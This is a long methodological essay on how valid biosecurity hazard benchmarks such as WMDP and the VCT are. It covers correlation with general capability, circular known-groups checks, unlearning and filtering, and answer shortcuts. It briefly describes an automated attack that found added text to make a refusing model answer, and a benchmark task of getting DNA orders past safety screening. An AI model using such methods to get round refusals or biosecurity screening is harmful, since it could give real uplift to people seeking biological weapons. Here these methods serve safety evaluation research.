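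The remainder leaves out part of what researchers would like to measure, because hazard-specific capability (H) tends to rise with general capability (G). Suppose H = d + k × G + u, where u is the part of H unrelated to G. Substituting this into the first equation gives

score = (a + c × d) + (b + c × k) × G + c × u + error.

The slope of the fitted line is b + c × k, so it includes all the hazard-specific capability that rises with general capability. The remainder contains only c × u and the error.

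### Four invented models

The table applies this method to four invented models. The best-fitting line is: predicted hazard score = 10 + 1 × general capability.

| Model | General capability | Predicted hazard score | Actual hazard score | Remainder | Remainder on a routine biology test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (2023) | 10 | 20 | 17 | −3 | −2 |
| B (2024) | 20 | 30 | 36 | +6 | +4 |
| C (2025) | 30 | 40 | 37 | −3 | −2 |
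| D (2026) | 40 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The hazard scores rise with every model generation, so the benchmark passes the known-groups check. But general capability alone accounts for 90% of the variation in these scores. The squared differences from the average score add up to 554, while the squared differences from the scores that general capability predicts add up to 54.

Model B is the exception. It scores one point lower than the newer model C but six points higher than its general capability predicts. The six extra points may reflect skill in biology overall rather than unusual hazardous knowledge. The last column repeats the calculation for a test of routine biology, and B beats its prediction there too. Every model's hazard remainder is 1.5 times its biology remainder, so if the researchers add routine biology to the regression as a second predictor, the hazard remainders fall to zero.

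If B's biology remainder had been zero, its six extra points would have been stronger evidence of something specific to the hazard. But four models are far too few for a real estimate, because a line with two or three adjustable constants can fit four points closely by chance.

### What else the remainder may contain

Release date can affect the part of a hazard score that general capability doesn't explain. A later model may have seen more recent virology papers in training, or the benchmark's own questions if someone posted them online. Researchers can add release date as another predictor, but later models also tend to be better because of real progress, and this adjustment removes some of that progress too.

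If a developer removes papers on pathogens before training, the model should score lower than predicted on a hazard benchmark, which lowers the remainder. Part of that shortfall would come from missing hazardous knowledge, but part could come from missing knowledge of ordinary medicine. Filters can also catch harmless text, such as the phrase "inactivated vaccine", which the keyword list flagged.

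Refusals lower the remainder even when knowledge is unchanged, and a general-capability score may not predict them well. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyses the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks, none of which tests hazardous knowledge, and finds three separate abilities behind the scores. One is strictness of refusal, which is almost uncorrelated (0.01) with the ability behind TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

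The general-capability score also contains errors, which make the fitted line too flat. The strongest models then tend to score above the line and the weakest below it, even on a test with no hazardous content, such as a history quiz. Since the strongest models are usually the newest, this pattern could easily be mistaken for growing hazardous knowledge.

### Safetywashing and WMDP

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on WMDP and many other safety benchmarks follow general capability, because they worried that developers could present ordinary capability improvements as progress on safety.

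1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, including tests of common sense, mathematics and medical knowledge.
2. They rescaled each benchmark to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that tests with a wider spread of scores would not count for more.
3. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores on which the models differed most. Each model's value on this sum was its capabilities score. For example, Mixtral 8x22B had 4.85 and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B had −7.56.
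4. They calculated the rank correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark. A rank correlation compares only the order of the models, and is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

The weighted sum captured 70.8% of the variation in scores across the 12 benchmarks. Ren and colleagues also correlated scores on each safety benchmark with the computing power used to train the models, which they knew or could estimate for 21 of them.

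| Part of WMDP | Correlation with capabilities score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | −0.875 | −0.911 |
| Chemistry | −0.811 | −0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | −0.860 | −0.857 |

The correlations are negative because Ren and colleagues scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer. They reversed the WMDP scores, since a model that answers more of those questions correctly counts as less safe. Without the reversal, the correlation for biology is +0.875, so more capable models usually answer more questions correctly.

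This is a strong relationship. Ren and colleagues compared their results with the correlation of 0.815 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams meant to measure similar things. They also found that GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, correlated at 0.777 with the capabilities score, and concluded that it offered little insight beyond general capability. By that standard, WMDP also offers little insight beyond general capability, but they interpreted WMDP's results as a sign that a model's potential for weaponisation increases with its capability.

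They also concluded that benchmarks like WMDP are not prone to safetywashing. This is right for the problem they were studying, because a developer can't pass off a more capable model as safer if the extra capability worsens its safety score. But this conclusion follows from the reversed scoring and is not evidence of whether WMDP measures hazardous knowledge.

The correlation would probably be lower in a stricter comparison, for two reasons. The 12 ordinary benchmarks included a medical exam and MMLU, which has questions on biology and virology, so the capabilities score already covered some of WMDP-Bio's subject matter. The models also differed greatly in ability. As Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out, models separated by years differ on almost any task, which raises correlations between benchmarks. Among models of similar age and size, WMDP scores might follow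 general capability much less closely.

### One general factor or several

Other studies also find that a single number captures most of the differences between models. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and only slightly lower, at 0.68, for pairs in different categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. A factor is a hidden quantity that researchers infer from tests whose scores rise and fall together. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a figure of 90%, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks.

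The variation left after the main factor is hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second component that is only borderline significant. Models score high on it if they are good at tasks that require acting over many steps and bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. This component has no obvious connection with hazard.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, asked whether the general factor is a capability or a stand-in for a model's size. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 downloadable models on 19 sets of puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, which cover subjects such as logic, sarcasm and sports. The average rank correlation between pairs of sets was 0.64. Kearns then predicted each score from the model's number of parameters and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores.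 The average fell to 0.48, so size explains part of the overlap between the tests, but much of it remains.

Kearns proposed a structured capabilities model, in which an AI model's size influences several hidden capabilities, and these, along with error, produce its scores. In an ordinary factor model, one factor had accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared, whereas the three largest factors in the structured model accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns attributes the change partly to separating size from capability. But the structured model also replaced the straight-line relationship between capabilities and scores with an S-shaped curve, and a version with the curve but no term for size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%). The curve probably explains most of the change, so the apparent strength of a general factor depends a lot on how researchers model the scores.

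The structured model also predicted scores on a withheld set of puzzles with a lower average squared error than an existing method (1.16 compared with 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant.

Developers rarely publish the size of leading models, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used release date instead. Zhu took the scores of 421 model configurations on 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard in July 2026. Four of the benchmarks were "economic", meaning they imitated paid professional work or multi-step tasks. The main analysis used the 96 configurations with scores on all 12 to test whether the economic benchmarks measure something distinct.

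In a structural test, Zhu removed the effect of release date from every score and found that the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. In a predictive test, Zhu withheld one economic benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other 11. Predictions from a single general average explained 77% of the variation in the withheld scores, and predictions from three factors explained 81%.

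The three factors therefore contained information that a single average missed. But they also predicted the other eight benchmarks better than the average did, so the gain does not show that the economic benchmarks are special. The gain also disappeared when Zhu used decision trees instead of linear models.

Release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for it cut that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for this 14.9-percentage-point drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7, so the true change could be zero.

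Neither Kearns nor Zhu studied hazard benchmarks, so their results cannot show whether WMDP or the VCT measures anything distinct from general ability, but their methods could help to find out. Kearns uses a standard requirement from psychology, that tests of the same capability should correlate more strongly with one another than with tests of different capabilities. The VCT and HPCT should therefore correlate more strongly with each other than with the MBCT, even after adjustment for release date. A predictive version would check whether adding a model's HPCT score improves a prediction of its VCT score based on its general capability and MBCT score.

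### Thirteen models on four biology tests

Reflection AI compared Beam with 12 other downloadable models on the VCT, HPCT, MBCT and WCB. It used only the 107 VCT questions without images. The 12 models include Kimi K2.6 and its successor, K3. The table shows six of the models, and "at most" marks an upper limit inferred from the published rankings.

| Model | MBCT | WCB | VCT | HPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
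| Kimi K3 | 59.3% | 47.9% | 50.5% | 60% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 59% | 43.4% | At most 52% | 60% |
| Inkling 1T | 51.8% | At most 43.4% | 55.5% | At most 60% |
| GLM-5.2 | At most 52.3% | At most 43.4% | 56.4% | 60.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | At most 52.3% | At most 43.4% | 50.5% | At most 60% |
| Beam | 48.5% | 37.9% | 52% | 61% |

The newer Kimi model, K3, leads the older one by at least 7 points on routine biology and at least 4.5 on WCB's research problems, but the two tie on the VCT. The tie is weak evidence that the VCT measures something besides general ability or routine biology, since otherwise K3 should have led there too. It would count as a failure for someone who expected the VCT to rank the generations correctly.

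GLM-5.2 is a clearer case. It trails K3 by at least 7 points on the MBCT but leads it by 5.9 on the VCT. Beam is similar. It ranks eighth of the 13 models on both the MBCT and WCB, but ties for third on the VCT and comes first on the HPCT. On the MBCT, it is over 10 points behind K3. This pattern resembles the invented case of virologists who beat other molecular biologists on the VCT but lose to them on the MBCT.

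Test format and refusals are weak explanations for the reversals. The MBCT, VCT and HPCT have the same select-all format, so skill with it should help a model on all three. Refusals are unlikely to explain Beam's relative strength in virology, because any effect they had on the virology scores would probably have lowered Beam's more than K3's. On BioTIER, a SecureBio test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, Beam correctly refused 64.6% of the high-risk requests and K3 at most 35.9%.

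Chance is a better explanation for part of the pattern. The tests have only 96 to 200 questions each, so differences of a few points mean little, and on the HPCT only one point separates the top five models. Thirteen models also make 78 pairs, and picking the most striking reversals after seeing the results overstates them.

Even if the reversals are real, they are evidence of a capability specific to virology rather than to weapons. The VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and a model could do well on it because its developer added more papers on vaccines and cell culture to the training data. Comparison with the MBCT helps remove the effect of routine biology, but separating hazard knowledge from general virology knowledge would also require a test of harmless virology.

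The models also rank differently on the tests closer to misuse. On ABC-Bench's task of getting DNA orders past safety screening, K3 came first with 46.2% and Beam eleventh with 27.9%, although Beam scored slightly higher than K3 on both the VCT and HPCT. The screening task requires a model to use software over many steps, so planning ability may matter more there than knowledge of viruses. The regression's single term for hazard-specific capability is therefore probably too simple.

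Reflection AI also compared Beam and K3 in a small uplift trial. Twenty people without scientific backgrounds, ten using each model, had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. K3's users averaged 6.6 points and Beam's 0.4, but 17 of the 20 scored zero, and one person accounted for about 85% of the K3 group's total. The trial is too small to show which benchmark ranking is the better guide to uplift.

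### If danger rises with general capability

WMDP could still be a valid test even if all these correlations hold. A model that reasons better and knows more science may well be more useful to an attacker. If so, danger should rise with general capability, and a hazard benchmark whose scores did not rise with it would be suspect. Ren and colleagues took much the same view. They gave arguments for and against such a relationship for other kinds of benchmark, but thought it too obvious here to need them.

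This defence is sound with respect to validity. Reading and arithmetic scores rise together among children of mixed ages, but that does not make the reading test invalid. In the earlier equation, k could be large and u close to zero. The benchmark would then follow hazard-specific capability closely even though the regression left almost no remainder. A small remainder shows that the two capabilities rise together in the models tested, but it cannot show that hazard-specific capability is absent.

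A strong correlation with general capability undermines the claim that a hazard benchmark adds information. If a developer can predict a new model's WMDP score to within two points from its general capability, the developer learns little from running WMDP. A report that lists rising scores on a general benchmark and several hazard benchmarks may then contain much less independent evidence than it appears to.

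Hazard benchmarks add the most information when a model's hazardous capability differs from what its general capability would predict. Unlearning hardly changed Zephyr-7B's MMLU score but more than halved its WMDP-Bio score, so a prediction based on MMLU would have missed almost all of the drop. The correlations in *Safetywashing* come from ordinary base and chat models. They describe what usually happens when developers train a larger model, not what WMDP can detect after a developer deliberately removes some knowledge.

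Individual questions may also be more informative than total scores. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, which estimates each question's difficulty and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. They found that many tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are mostly on difficult tasks that they think are relevant to real-world risks.

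Knowing which tasks newer models have improved on is more useful than knowing that their average score has gone up. But once models can do the easy tasks, any further gains have to come from the difficult ones, whether or not those are dangerous. A better comparison would match the risk-relevant tasks with equally difficult tasks in harmless biology. If newer models improved more on the risk-relevant tasks, general progress alone would not explain the gains.

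## When the groups are defined by the test they are used to check

A known-groups check depends on knowing each group's capability before seeing its scores. With an altered model, though, the easiest evidence that it has lost its hazardous knowledge is a low score on a hazard benchmark. If someone then cites that low score as evidence for the benchmark, the argument is circular. For WMDP, it goes like this:

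1. The altered model scores low on WMDP.
2. A model that scores low on WMDP lacks hazardous knowledge.
3. Therefore, the altered model lacks hazardous knowledge.
4. A test is valid if it gives a low score to a model that lacks hazardous knowledge and a high score to the original.
5. Therefore, WMDP is valid.

Premise 1 is an observation that anyone can repeat. Premise 4 is the usual known-groups reasoning, stated too strongly. Premise 2 is the problem, because it assumes that low WMDP scores are trustworthy, which is already much of the conclusion. Anyone defending the benchmark has to support step 3 with other evidence, such as a record of the documents used to train the model.

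The circular version can produce a large gap even when the test is irrelevant to the hazard. Suppose someone relabels a quiz on capital cities as a test of hazardous biology, then trains a copy of a model until it fails the quiz. The original scores 90% and the copy 25%, but the training guaranteed a gap whether or not the quiz measured biology. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the 65-point gap should not change anyone's confidence in the quiz.

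Real cases are less extreme. Researchers may tune a model to score low on the test, base the test and the definition of the group on the same documents, or choose questions because the groups answered them differently.

### Tuning the model to the test

WMDP influenced which unlearned model Li and colleagues ended up with, even though they did not train on its questions. They wanted a method that could remove a whole field of knowledge using a limited sample of texts. They defined success as lower accuracy on WMDP with little change on MMLU and MT-Bench. For biology, the topics in their "novice" and "expert" prompts were the names of WMDP-Bio's categories. They also compared several settings, including which layer to alter and how many batches of text to train on, by the resulting accuracy on WMDP and MMLU.

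Searching for a model with a low WMDP score is a sensible way to develop an unlearning method. But the search will produce a model with a low score, so that score is poor evidence that the benchmark is valid.

Luck probably plays only a small part, because WMDP-Bio is long. Suppose a search produces 100 altered models that would each get 35% right on an endless supply of similar questions. On WMDP-Bio's 1,520 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the lowest of the 100 would typically be about 32% if their errors are independent. On a 100-question test, the standard error would be 4.8 points and the lowest score about 23%, which is below chance.

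A more serious worry is that the search might select settings that disrupt the model's use of the answer format. Li and colleagues took a model's answer to be whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gave the highest probability. A model might retain the relevant knowledge but lose the ability to pick the right letter whenever a question contains virological terms. It would then score near chance on WMDP-Bio and normally on most of MMLU.

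In a small experiment, Li and colleagues reworded two multiple-choice questions, one on biology and one on cybersecurity, as open requests, which the original Yi-34B refused. They then used an automated attack to search for added text that would make the model answer. The attack worked on the original model in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500. So, at least on these two requests, the unlearned model failed at more than choosing letters. But someone who knows no virology can still write a fluent wrong answer, so gibberish is more a sign of damage to the model than of ignorance.

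Researchers can tune the high group too. O'Brien and colleagues gave the last stage of training a larger share of scientific text than a similar published recipe, partly to raise the unfiltered model's WMDP-Bio score. That score is therefore weak evidence for the benchmark. The gap between the unfiltered and filtered models is better evidence. The researchers tuned the keyword list by how well it sorted documents rather than by whether the benchmark scores separated, so the check could have failed.

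Researchers can make the same mistake with people. If they exclude virologists who do badly on a test because they "can't have been real experts", the gap between the remaining virologists and the novices will widen, whatever the test measures.

### Taking the group and the test from the same papers

The papers that Li and colleagues used to write the WMDP-Bio questions are also in their forget corpus, the collection of hazardous texts used for unlearning. The corpus has 24,453 papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. That is about 16 papers per question, so Li and colleagues probably wrote no questions from most of them.

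To see why a shared source matters, suppose a field has 100,000 papers and a test has 1,000 questions, each about a finding reported in a different paper and nowhere else. Removing those 1,000 papers from a model's training data could lower its score to chance while leaving it 99% of the field's literature. The test would separate the filtered model from the unfiltered one, but only by detecting which had been trained on those papers. Li and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their test, which may reward memorised facts because many of its biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data.

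In the cybersecurity half of their study, the corpus was less closely connected to the test. Li and colleagues searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for terms such as "binary exploitation" and kept the passages that a language model rated at least 9 out of 10 for relevance to offensive hacking. The corpus and WMDP-Cyber shared topics but no known sources, yet unlearning lowered Zephyr-7B's score to chance. This suggests that a large drop does not require shared sources, although the researchers had tuned this model too.

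O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from the biology forget corpus. The main text of *Deep Ignorance* gives all 24,453 papers as the source of the keyword list, while an appendix gives only the 15,231 assigned to training the filter. Either way, the filter and the benchmark questions share a source.

But the filter removed much more than the papers behind the questions. The strong version removed roughly 35 million documents from the first stage of training alone, and the keyword list caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test set that had not contributed any keywords.

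The filtered models' resistance to further training is more direct evidence, because O'Brien and colleagues trained them on the forget corpus itself, going through it twice. If WMDP-Bio measured only whether a model had read the papers in that corpus, this training should have quickly closed the gap. The result makes the simplest version of the shared-source explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a model may have to encounter a fact many times before it can recall it.

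Their open-book and closed-book questions are only partly independent. They are new and have a different author, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it wrote them from abstracts in the same forget corpus.

### The 122 withheld questions

Li and colleagues checked whether WMDP stands in for more dangerous knowledge. While assembling the benchmark, they removed 122 biosecurity questions that contained sensitive information and kept them private. They later tested Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B on these questions, before and after unlearning. Each version had similar accuracy on the private and public questions, and they concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

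The result is good evidence that unlearning generalised to unseen questions. If the search had found settings that worked only on the public questions, the unlearned models should have scored higher on the private ones. With 122 questions, a score near 30% has a standard error of about 4 points, so the check could have missed a modest difference but not a large one.

The drop is much weaker evidence that the benchmark is valid. Both sets of questions came from the same project, with the same threat models and four-option format, and perhaps from some of the same papers. A model that had merely become unable to choose a letter after reading virological terms would fail both sets equally. The drop was also not specific to dangerous material, since both unlearned models fell to about chance on MMLU's introductory virology questions too, and that does not show that those questions are a good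 proxy for knowledge of weapons.

Li and colleagues also cite this experiment as showing that models with lower WMDP scores are less capable of malicious use. That goes too far, because no one in the experiment attempted misuse or even a laboratory task. The experiment relates scores on the public questions to scores on questions that experts considered too sensitive to publish. This evidence is somewhat closer to harm than the public scores alone, but it depends on the experts' judgement of what is dangerous and on the assumption that answering such questions helps someone cause harm.

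### When overlap is legitimate

A filter and a test aimed at the same field should share content, because otherwise the filter would not lower the score and the filtered model would be no use as a low group. Similarly, a school that wants a low group for a French test needs pupils who have had no French lessons, and those lessons will contain many of the words on the test. The overlap is reasonable if the test-maker drew the words from French in general, but circular if the school obtained the test's word list and removed only those words from the lessons.

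Researchers can tell the two cases apart by writing new questions about the same field from sources that neither the filter nor the original test used. Suppose a filtered model scores 15 points lower than an otherwise identical unfiltered model on the original test. If it also scores 13 points lower on the new questions, missing knowledge of the field probably explains most of the original gap. If it scores only 2 points lower, the original test was mostly measuring whether a model had been trained on particular sources.

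### Choosing questions because the groups differed

Researchers can define both groups properly and still create a gap between their scores by choosing which questions to keep. GPQA, a graduate-level science test with 448 four-option questions, is an example, although it is not a hazard benchmark. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in the relevant fields scored 65%, while skilled people from outside the field scored 34% despite having web access and spending over 30 minutes per question on average.

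Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Vals AI, which evaluates language models, gives the condition for non-experts as no more than one correct answer out of three. (The actual rule for experts was slightly looser, because some questions qualified if one expert was right and the other had made a clear mistake.)

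This kind of selection can create a gap from pure noise. Suppose that all five people guess on every question.

- Both experts are right with a probability of 0.25² = 0.0625.
- At most one of the three non-experts is right with a probability of 0.75³ + 3 × 0.25 × 0.75² ≈ 0.844.
- A question meets both conditions with a probability of 0.0625 × 0.844 ≈ 0.053, so about 24 of 448 questions survive.

On those 24 questions, the experts' score is 100% by construction. The non-experts average 17%, since on each question they are equally likely to have no correct answers or one out of three. The experts lead by 83 points without knowing anything, but new experts and new non-experts would both average 25%.

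GPQA can't consist entirely of such questions, because 198 survived rather than 24. In a more realistic example, half the questions are good and half are poor. Experts have a 90% chance of answering a good question correctly and non-experts have a 30% chance, while both have a 40% chance on a poor one. Experts then score 65% overall and non-experts 35%, close to the real scores, and about 165 questions survive.

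| Invented case | Questions and people | Experts | Non-experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone guesses | All questions | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| | Selected questions, same people | 100% | 17% | 83 |
| | Selected questions, new people | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Half the questions are good | All questions | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| | Selected questions, same people | 100% | 19% | 81 |
| | Selected questions, new people | 83% | 31% | 52 |

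In the second case, selection does improve the test, because 86% of the questions it keeps are good. Selection raises the gap that new people would show from 30 points to 52, but the answers used for selection give a gap of 81, which exaggerates the improvement.

Keeping the questions that separate two groups is a legitimate way to build a test. Psychologists developed the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a personality questionnaire, this way. But it is a mistake to count the answers used to choose the questions as evidence that the finished test works.

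Statisticians call this circular analysis, or double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes it as using the same data first to characterise the variables and then to draw statistical conclusions from them. But *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that reusing data does not always invalidate a conclusion. That depends on whether the selection rule favours the result. If GPQA's developers had kept the questions that exactly three of the five people answered correctly, regardless of group, experts and non-experts who were all guessing would both average 60% on them, so the rule would not create a gap between the groups.

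OpenAI has since recruited new experts with PhDs to take GPQA Diamond, and compared them with its o1 model in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). The experts scored just under 70% and o1 scored 78%, according to a news report quoted in HumanProgress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. LabIndex, a website that lists benchmark results, gives expert accuracy on the Diamond questions as 81.3%, apparently from the original validation. If that is right, o1 scored higher than the new experts but lower than the experts whose answers had helped to select the questions.

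The difference of about 11 points is in the direction selection would produce, but the new experts may also have been less skilled or worked under different conditions. OpenAI compared experts with a model, so its study doesn't measure how far new experts would lead new non-experts.

Selection can also make it harder to find bad questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used the responses of stronger and weaker models to look for questions whose official answers might be wrong. It flagged 6 of 165 GPQA Diamond questions. On these, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones tended to agree on an answer that GPQA counts as wrong. The audit treated GPQA's answers as correct because non-experts could not reliably judge them, so it counted all six as false alarms. That may be right, since the wrong options are meant to be tempting. But if an official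 answer is wrong, a non-expert who gives the right one is marked wrong, which makes the question more likely to pass the selection rule.

### Breaking the circle

The most direct remedy is to define the groups by training data or credentials instead of benchmark scores. These definitions are imperfect, but errors unrelated to the test usually shrink a gap rather than create one. Suppose real virologists score 25% and novices 5%. If a fifth of the "virologists" have only a novice's knowledge, their group's average falls to 21% and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. Excluding virologists because they scored low would widen the gap.

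Researchers should also use questions that other people wrote from other sources. MMLU's virology questions provide some evidence of this kind for the unlearned models, but they share WMDP's four-option format and are harmless. TroubleshootingBench would be a more independent check, since its questions come from procedures that scientists used in their own laboratories.

Li and colleagues suggest writing questions from papers published after a model's training data ends, to reduce the effect of memorisation. Such questions would be especially useful for comparing a filtered model with its unfiltered twin, because neither could have been trained on those papers. If the unfiltered model still did better, its lead would have to come from something broader than recalling them, such as a better understanding of the field.

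Researchers need separate data for tuning and validation. They can use half of the questions to choose an unlearning method's settings and save the other half for the final comparison. Half of WMDP-Bio is 760 questions, which is enough to detect a large gap. A random split protects against settings that suit particular questions by luck, but both halves still have the same authors, format and sources.

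Checking a test like GPQA Diamond requires new experts and non-experts. Its developers selected each question based on how the original experts and non-experts had answered it, so those answers exaggerate the gap between the groups, even in a random half of the 198 questions. The new groups would have to answer the same questions, and researchers should keep any on which the groups don't differ.

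## Scores near chance, near zero or near the maximum

Even well-chosen groups can get similar scores if a test is much too hard or easy for them. In a floor effect, both groups score so close to the bottom of the test's range that a real difference between them hardly shows. In a ceiling effect, the same thing happens near the top. Guessing can raise the bottom of the range above zero, and errors in the answer key can lower the top below 100%.

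### The curve linking ability to scores

Item response theory links ability to the chance of a correct answer with an S-shaped curve. A common version is

P = c + (1 − c) ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a sets how steeply the curve rises, and c is the chance that someone with almost no ability guesses correctly. The plot shows a four-option question (c = 0.25) with a = 1 and b = 0. Points are rounded to the nearest 10%.

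```
Chance of a correct answer
100% |                              *   *
 90% |                          *
 80% |                      *
 70% |
 60% |                  *
 50% |              *
 40% |
 30% |  *   *   *
 20% |
     +------------------------------------
       −4  −3  −2  −1   0   1   2   3   4
                     Ability
```

Suppose two groups that differ in ability by one unit take a test made up of such questions. They will score about 17 points apart if their abilities are −1 and 0, but only about 2 points apart if their abilities are −4 and −3, or 3 and 4.

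A small gap between groups is weak evidence that a test is invalid when scores are near either end of the scale. Such scores also make gaps on different tests hard to compare. If a virology test is so hard that novices score at its floor, the experts' lead in points will understate their lead in ability, and may look smaller than their lead on an easier test of routine biology.

### Chance levels and correction for guessing

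Blind guessing scores 25% on average when each question has four options and one right answer. In a select-all question with k statements, a test-taker can include or leave out each one, which gives 2^k possible selections, or 2^k − 1 without the empty one. Under exact-match scoring, a random non-empty selection is therefore right with a probability of

1 ÷ (2^k − 1).

A random selection of at least one statement has a 6.7% chance of being exactly right with four statements, 1.6% with six and 0.1% with ten. People rarely guess completely at random. Someone who correctly suspects that exactly three of six statements are true has a 5% chance of guessing which three, because there are only 20 possible selections. The unaided novices' 5.1% on the VCT could therefore be little better than guessing.

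The usual correction for guessing assumes that a test-taker either knows an answer or guesses blindly. If g is the chance level and K is the share of answers known, the expected score is s = K + (1 − K) × g, so

K = (s − g) ÷ (1 − g).

Li and colleagues used unlearning to lower Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP-Bio from 65.5% to 29.3%. After correction for guessing with g = 25%, these scores become 54% and about 6%. The gap grows from 36 points to 48, and the original model's score goes from a little over twice the unlearned model's to about nine times.

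The correction for guessing multiplies every difference by 4/3, including differences due to luck, so it doesn't make a gap more statistically significant. It also fails if people or models can guess better than chance, as they can on WMDP-Bio.

### Shortcuts in WMDP-Bio

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. They also found that three language models scored between 50% and 55% when shown the answer options without the questions. One of these models, Llama 3.3 70B, reportedly had no training data from after December 2023, three months before WMDP became public, so it probably hadn't memorised the answers.

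Their first remedy was to drop every question that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone. Independent random guessing would have produced about 20 such questions (one in 64) among the 1,273 in the version they used. There were 405, and dropping them left 868. The published percentages imply that the three models would score about 34%, 29% and 27% on those 868 from the options alone. These scores are much closer to chance, but the filter used only these three models' answers, so another model might find more shortcuts in the remaining questions.

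Some of the 405 questions may still be good tests of knowledge. One is about what a certain enzyme does in influenza viruses, and each option is a statement about the enzyme. A model with knowledge of the enzyme could pick the true statement without being shown the question. This may help explain why the unfiltered model outscored the strongly filtered one by 24 points on the dropped questions but only 8.5 points on the rest. Dropping questions to remove shortcuts also removed many of those that best separated the two models.

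The second remedy hides the options. The researchers gave the model a question and calculated how probable it found each of the four answers as a continuation, then took the most probable one as its choice. They adjusted for length, because a long answer has a low total probability simply for having more words:

score of an answer = (sum of the log probabilities of its tokens) ÷ (number of tokens).

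For example, a four-token answer with a probability of 0.5 per token has a total probability of about 0.06. A two-token answer at 0.3 per token has a higher total, 0.09, but the four-token answer ranks higher after the adjustment. The method can't handle questions with options such as "all of the above", so the researchers used OpenAI's o3 to identify 197 unsuitable questions and kept the other 1,076.

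Llama 3.1 8B scored 72% on the full test, 65% on the 868 questions and 46% on the 1,076 questions without visible options. The ranking of models can also change. Google's Gemma 3 4B beat the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model by 8 points on the full test and 9 on the 868 questions, but the two tied at 36% without visible options. Gemma's lead probably came largely from comparing options well, which WMDP-Bio is not meant to measure.

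With the options hidden, however, the unfiltered model scores 36%, only 11 points above chance, which leaves little room for a weaker model to score lower.

### Scores too low for simple ignorance

A model that lacked only hazardous knowledge could still choose the longest answer or use subtler clues of the same kind, so it should score well above 25% on the full WMDP-Bio. If an altered model scores close to 25%, the alteration may have disrupted how it answers questions as well as what it knows. This is an inference, since nobody has directly observed the unlearned Zephyr failing to use shortcuts.

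The filtered models can help test this because nobody altered them after training. They scored about 40% on the full test but close to chance when the options weren't shown, so most of their margin above chance probably came from the options. On the 405 shortcut questions, the strongly filtered model scored 49% and the weakly filtered model scored 57%.

These results support the inference. Before unlearning, Zephyr was better at WMDP-Bio than the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model, so it could presumably use shortcuts at least as well. If unlearning had removed only knowledge, Zephyr would more likely have scored around 40% than 29%. On that rough assumption, about 11 of the 36 points that separate the two versions of Zephyr are unrelated to hazardous knowledge. But Zephyr and the *Deep Ignorance* model were trained differently, and Li and colleagues used a larger version of the test.

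The filtered models may also know some of the answers, in which case 40% is too high an estimate of what a model would score if it knew none of them. *SHRED* (2026), which proposes another unlearning method, questions the assumption that WMDP's answers come from the texts that researchers use for unlearning. It reports that 92.9% of correct answers in WMDP-Bio, but only 46.1% in WMDP-Cyber, share a word of at least seven letters with those texts, and many of these matches were coincidental. A model that lost everything in those texts, but nothing else, could therefore still answer some questions from other knowledge, which is another reason to expect it to score above 25%.

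*Leak@k* (2025) reports a more direct test of how unlearned models answer, in which WMDP-Bio questions had a fifth option, an apology for not knowing the answer. The original model chose this option 12.4% of the time, a version unlearned with RMU (the later name for Li and colleagues' method) 62.5%, and a version unlearned with another method, NPO, 94.2%.

A model that lacked the relevant knowledge and could report this might well choose the fifth option, the apology. But the test ranked the options by the probability of their wording, and the apology is the only one without biology. A model that unlearning had made bad at producing biological text would favour the apology even if it retained the knowledge needed to answer. The NPO version often produced gibberish when answering freely, which fits this second explanation. Giving the same five options to a filtered model would show how often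 a lack of knowledge alone leads to choosing the apology.

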